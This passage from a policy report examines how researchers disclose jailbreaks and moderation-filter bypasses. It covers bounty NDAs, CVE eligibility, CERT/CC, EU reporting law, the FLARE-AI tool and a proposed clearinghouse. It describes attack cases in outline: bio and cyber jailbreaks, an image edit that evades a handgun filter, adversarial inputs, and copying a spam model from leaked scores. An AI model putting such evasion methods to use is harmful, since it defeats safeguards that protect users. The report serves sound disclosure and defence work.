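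Trade-secret law, like contract, can limit what a researcher publishes. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered, on trade-secret grounds, the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones, according to *Running With Scissors* (2026), disclose.io's blog. A researcher who measures a filter's failure rate from outside has less to fear from such a claim than one who relies on leaked documents or material a company supplied in confidence.

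Private programmes go further and use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for biological jailbreaks, which researchers can join only if they apply with relevant experience, are accepted and sign an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rule against disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

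Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these non-disclosure agreements have no end date, unlike the embargo in ordinary coordinated disclosure. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

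The companies have a serious reason for secrecy. A jailbreak that works on questions about biological weapons could give an attacker dangerous instructions before the developer blocks it. The instructions remain dangerous after that, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential.

This reason doesn't apply to everything the agreements cover. An attacker would learn little from knowing that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how many weeks the company took to fix it, but governments and customers would learn a lot about the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers publish a general account after a repair or a reasonable period, notify governments, and report a shared flaw to other developers. The case for permanent secrecy is weaker still for most moderation filters.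 An edited photograph of a handgun contains nothing dangerous in itself, so there is little reason to keep the flaw secret once the filter reliably catches the edit.

In 2026 Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. The channel followed the US government's shutdown of access to the model within days of its launch, reportedly because of such a jailbreak.

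Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyberattacks and secretive about biology. Part of the reason may also be that defenders can repair software that a jailbroken model has helped someone attack, while instructions for a biological weapon stay useful for years. By this reasoning, a company would be at least as open about most moderation bypasses as about cyber jailbreaks.

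The open channel pays nothing, whereas Anthropic's biology programme offers up to $35,000, so researchers who want to publish give up the reward. Those who depend on bounties for a living have a strong incentive to agree not to publish, so the researchers who find the most flaws may be the least likely to tell the public about them.

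## What can a researcher do when a company does not answer or a flaw affects several companies?

A researcher whose report goes unanswered can try another contact at the company, then a coordinator, a CVE entry, an incident database, a regulator, the press and, finally, publication without the company's agreement. Only a regulator can order a company to act, and the laws regulators enforce cover few moderation flaws. The other routes involve people the company may find harder to ignore.

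### Another contact, then a coordinator

If a company doesn't answer, the report may simply have reached the wrong team. Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, so a report about a comment filter could sit in the security team's inbox instead of reaching the trust-and-safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to draw attention to jailbreaks by contacting people they knew on the right teams, an option most researchers don't have. A second message should give the date of the first one and the researcher's intended publication date.

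Some companies have agreed to answer requests for CVE numbers, which identify flaws in the CVE catalogue. These companies are CVE numbering authorities, which the CVE programme authorises to assign the numbers, often for flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require them to respond in a timely manner. Since 25 August 2026 they must also accept requests without imposing terms that would obstruct publication of the entry. A numbering authority that takes reports only through a bounty with a strict non-disclosure agreement therefore loses its right to decide first whether a flaw gets a number.

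If the company still doesn't reply, CERT/CC can contact it on the researcher's behalf. CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports about any company's systems and has a 45-day publication deadline, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring it. But CERT/CC can't force a company to fix a flaw, and its reporting form is for vulnerabilities, so it may exclude many methods of getting past a filter.

### When can a hosted system get a CVE number?

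A CVE number is a public identifier that other researchers, customers and journalists can use to refer to a flaw. For a time, only the provider of a cloud service could assign or request a number for a flaw in it. The current rules lift that restriction and forbid numbering authorities from rejecting a flaw solely because it is in a cloud service or an AI system. If the affected product exists only as a hosted service, the entry must carry a tag saying so.

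The flaw must also have a security impact, which many moderation flaws lack. Even a flaw that has one may not qualify, because under rule 4.1.6 a way to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule gives two examples of exceptions: the technique is fundamentally ineffective, or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.

The photo edit that got handguns past the marketplace's filter would probably not qualify for a number, because the filter still blocked 92% of unedited handgun pictures and so was not fundamentally ineffective. The FastChat flaw is more likely to qualify because a specific implementation fault, a copying mistake, kept one model's conversation from reaching the filter. Someone could still question whether forbidden text is a security problem. Under the rules, a numbering authority that can't reach a clear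 decision after a reasonable effort should err on the side of assigning a number.

Publishing a flaw gives a researcher a way to seek a CVE number without the company's cooperation. Suppose she publishes a flaw and immediately asks the company, which is a numbering authority, for a number. If it refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body within the CVE programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body has 72 hours from learning of the company's refusal or silence to get another organisation to assign a number. For an unpublished flaw, the equivalent rule covers refusal but not silence.

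Even then, the company doesn't have to fix the flaw, and it can dispute the entry, as Twitter did. The entry may also lack a severity score from the US government. *Policy Pulse* reported that since April 2026 the agency behind the national vulnerability database has prioritized flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. It no longer routinely adds its own score to the rest.

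### Two precedents from 2020

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, about neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors. An attacker can change an input to such a model slightly and get a completely different label. In a marketplace, for example, the model could label one photograph "handgun" and a nearly identical one "hairdryer". The attacks that CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

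CERT/CC described this as a vulnerability in the algorithm, so it did not name or notify any company. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended protecting the model with other safeguards and using adversarial training, which means including altered examples in the training data. It also warned that processing inputs before they reach the model doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it.

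The note is an official reference for a general problem, but it gave no particular company anything to repair. Because of it, a company should already know that its image classifier can be fooled, so a useful report has to show something more specific, such as how easily one edit fools the classifier and on how many pictures.

Eleven days later, the US vulnerability database (NVD) published an entry about a single company's filter, Proofpoint's email protection system. The system put its classifier's scores in email headers, the technical lines that travel with each message. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) explains that attackers could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and use what they learned from it to write malicious emails that scored well. The entry covers versions up to 8 September 2019 and links to two Proofpoint advisories. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from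 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

The Proofpoint entry describes a bypass, but the company could remove its cause, the exposed scores, so it would probably satisfy the exception in today's rule 4.1.6. A researcher who wants a CVE number for a filter bypass would therefore do well to look for a fault that makes it possible, such as a leaked score or a filter that receives the wrong text. The CVE programme's AI working group has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get numbers. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves.

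### Incident databases

Flaws that harm people but don't affect security fit better in an incident database. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor all accept reports about any company's AI system, including reports of hazards that haven't yet caused harm. A researcher could report Discord's mistaken bans to any of them. The AI Incident Database also accepts anonymous reports.

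An entry doesn't oblige the company to respond, but it helps journalists and regulators find similar cases. Its accuracy depends on the reports it is based on. For example, the OECD's entry on Discord conflicts with the company's explanation of the bug.

### What must companies report by law?

A regulator can demand information and impose fines, but only under a law that covers the problem. The table applies four EU laws to two kinds of flaw.

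| EU law | What a company must report | Recovery flaw that attackers are using | Way past a comment or image filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products | Probably covered if it is part of an installed app | Probably not covered |
| AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |
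| Digital Services Act | General figures on moderation, including accuracy | Not covered | No duty to report the individual flaw |
| NIS 2 Directive | Significant cybersecurity incidents | Covered if serious enough | Unlikely to be covered |

The Cyber Resilience Act has the strictest deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability and a full notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Reports go through a single platform to national security response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market.

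The Act applies to software that users install, but normally not to software that they only access remotely, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. It therefore covers Instagram's phone app but probably not the website. However, the manufacturer's remote software counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The European Commission's draft guidance from March 2026 gave identity and access management as an example of such a function, and the final guidance kept the same general test.

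Instagram's recovery tool would probably meet that test, since people need it to get back into the app. The attacks ended before the reporting duty began, but if they had started in October, Meta would probably have had 24 hours to warn the authorities. A moderation filter is different because people could still post without it. If a children's game advertises safe chat, a lawyer might argue that filtering is one of its functions, but a bypass would still have to count as a cybersecurity vulnerability.

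Only flaws that attackers are already using trigger the reporting duty. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, explains that the deadlines start once the company's initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that attackers are using the flaw. A researcher who has seen people sharing an attack method on Telegram should therefore include that evidence in the report, since it could start a legal deadline that a laboratory demonstration would not. However, the company reports to the authorities and doesn't have to tell the researcher when it does.

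Article 15 of the Act also allows anyone, including researchers, to report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national response team or ENISA. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, which should make unanswered messages less common. These requirements will cover older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

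Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. High-risk uses include credit scoring and screening job applicants, but not general content moderation or advertising review. A platform's tool for filtering job applications could therefore be covered even though its comment filter isn't. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, so anyone relying on Article 73 should check which date now applies.

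The Digital Services Act deals mainly with how platforms handle illegal content. Platforms must let people report such content, and Skadden's *Platform Regulation and Privacy* (2025) notes that the reporting form should require no personal data beyond a name and email address. Platforms must also describe their moderation, including algorithmic decisions, in their terms of use. These duties do not oblige them to tell a regulator about a particular way past a filter. A user can complain to a national regulator that a platform has broken the Act, so the complaint should identify the breach, such as ignoring notices of illegal content, and use the flaw as evidence.

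The NIS 2 Directive covers some hosted services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out, including social networks and online marketplaces, but it requires companies to report significant incidents, not every flaw. Breach notification laws in the United States likewise apply only after someone has gained access to personal data. Much of what the public knows about the Instagram takeovers, including the number of people affected, was disclosed because of these laws, but they would not have led to any disclosure about a filter that lets threats through.

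### The press and unilateral publication

When a company has no reporting channel, researchers often turn to journalists. An article by the security journalist Zack Whittaker, summarised in *Policy Pulse*, describes cases at Home Depot, the clothing retailer Express and other companies where people went to the press because they couldn't find a security contact. The companies that fared best then published a disclosure policy or set up a page for reports.

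Press attention can get results that a private report doesn't. Meta deleted its directory of advertising partners after Reuters presented evidence about fake investment ads. But journalists choose what to cover, and a filter that fails 8% of the time is less newsworthy than a hijacked White House account. A researcher who has agreed to a bounty program's rules may also break them by talking to a reporter.

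Publishing without the company's consent is the only step the researcher fully controls, and it can't be undone. It warns users and starts the 72-hour process for a CVE number, but it also informs attackers unless the researcher withholds the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present the case as a warning about companies that make legal threats or break their promises.

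### FLARE-AI and flaws shared by several companies

When several companies have the same flaw, even helpful ones rarely pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the launch announcement for FLARE-AI.

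To design the tool, the team compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database accepted anonymous reports. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, while the longest, from the AI attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, which the recipients considered critical for deciding what to handle first.

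FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the person answers yes to the last question, the form stops and directs them to the appropriate authorities, since even submitting the evidence may be a crime. Among the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI's question doesn't cover other material that may be illegal to possess, such as terrorist manuals.

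Otherwise, the form shows only relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The tool suggests organisations that should know about the flaw. The researcher chooses among them and downloads a copy of the report that other software can read. By default, the tool doesn't store the report.

When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of recipients, and the researcher had to send the report. The team had tested prototypes with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team had not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

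The launch announcement describes FLARE-AI as a tool for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, and its reports go mainly to AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. A researcher who finds a flaw in several marketplaces' image filters could use it to prepare a report for CERT/CC, but might still have to contact each marketplace. Because reports are easy to distribute, one false report written by a chatbot could waste triage time at a dozen companies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacks proper access controls.

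### Would an independent clearinghouse work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, modelled on CERT/CC. It would:

- accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked;
- grade their severity against a common standard;
- notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo;
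- help researchers publish afterwards, pay them a bounty, and release statistics on how quickly each developer fixed its models.

The participating developers would fund the bounties, but the proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the staff and outside experts. If developers paid for those too, a developer that disliked the statistics published about it could threaten to withdraw. Relying on a single government for funding is also risky. In April 2025 the US government extended its contract for the CVE programme by only 11 months, and supporters set up a separate foundation in case another organisation had to take over the programme. A fixed fee that developers committed to for several years would be safer than either arrangement.

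Independent grading would make it harder for developers to play down attacks on their own models. But all the leading developers would help write the standard, so they could set the bar for a serious flaw too high. Publishing the standard would let outsiders notice this. Moderation flaws would be harder to grade than jailbreaks because the harm depends on the platform. For example, a way to bypass a chat filter is more serious in a children's game than on a forum for accountants.

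The proposal's weakest point is that a store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by not keeping reports, but a clearinghouse needs them to compare severity and to let developers train their classifiers on shared examples. The clearinghouse can limit what attackers could steal by deleting the dangerous details once a flaw is fixed. If it received ten reports a month and developers took three months on average to fix each flaw, it would hold the details of about 30 reports at any time, compared with 600 if it kept everything for five years. But deletion would make it harder to check whether an old jailbreak works again on a new model.

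Some developers already cooperate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged for its members to share information, and Anthropic and three other companies produced the shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. That scale followed the shutdown of access to Claude Fable 5, but the episode could instead lead developers to avoid a body that would tell governments about each serious flaw as soon as it told the developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would also have to accept the kind of reports that their own programmes exclude.

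Platforms that moderate users' posts have less reason to join such a scheme, because a way past one platform's spam rules may depend on that platform's thresholds, while a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. The best candidates for sharing are techniques like Boucher's altered characters, which worked on classifiers from several companies. CERT/CC or a similar coordinator could handle reports of these techniques without a new institution, if it agreed to treat a filter bypass as a vulnerability.
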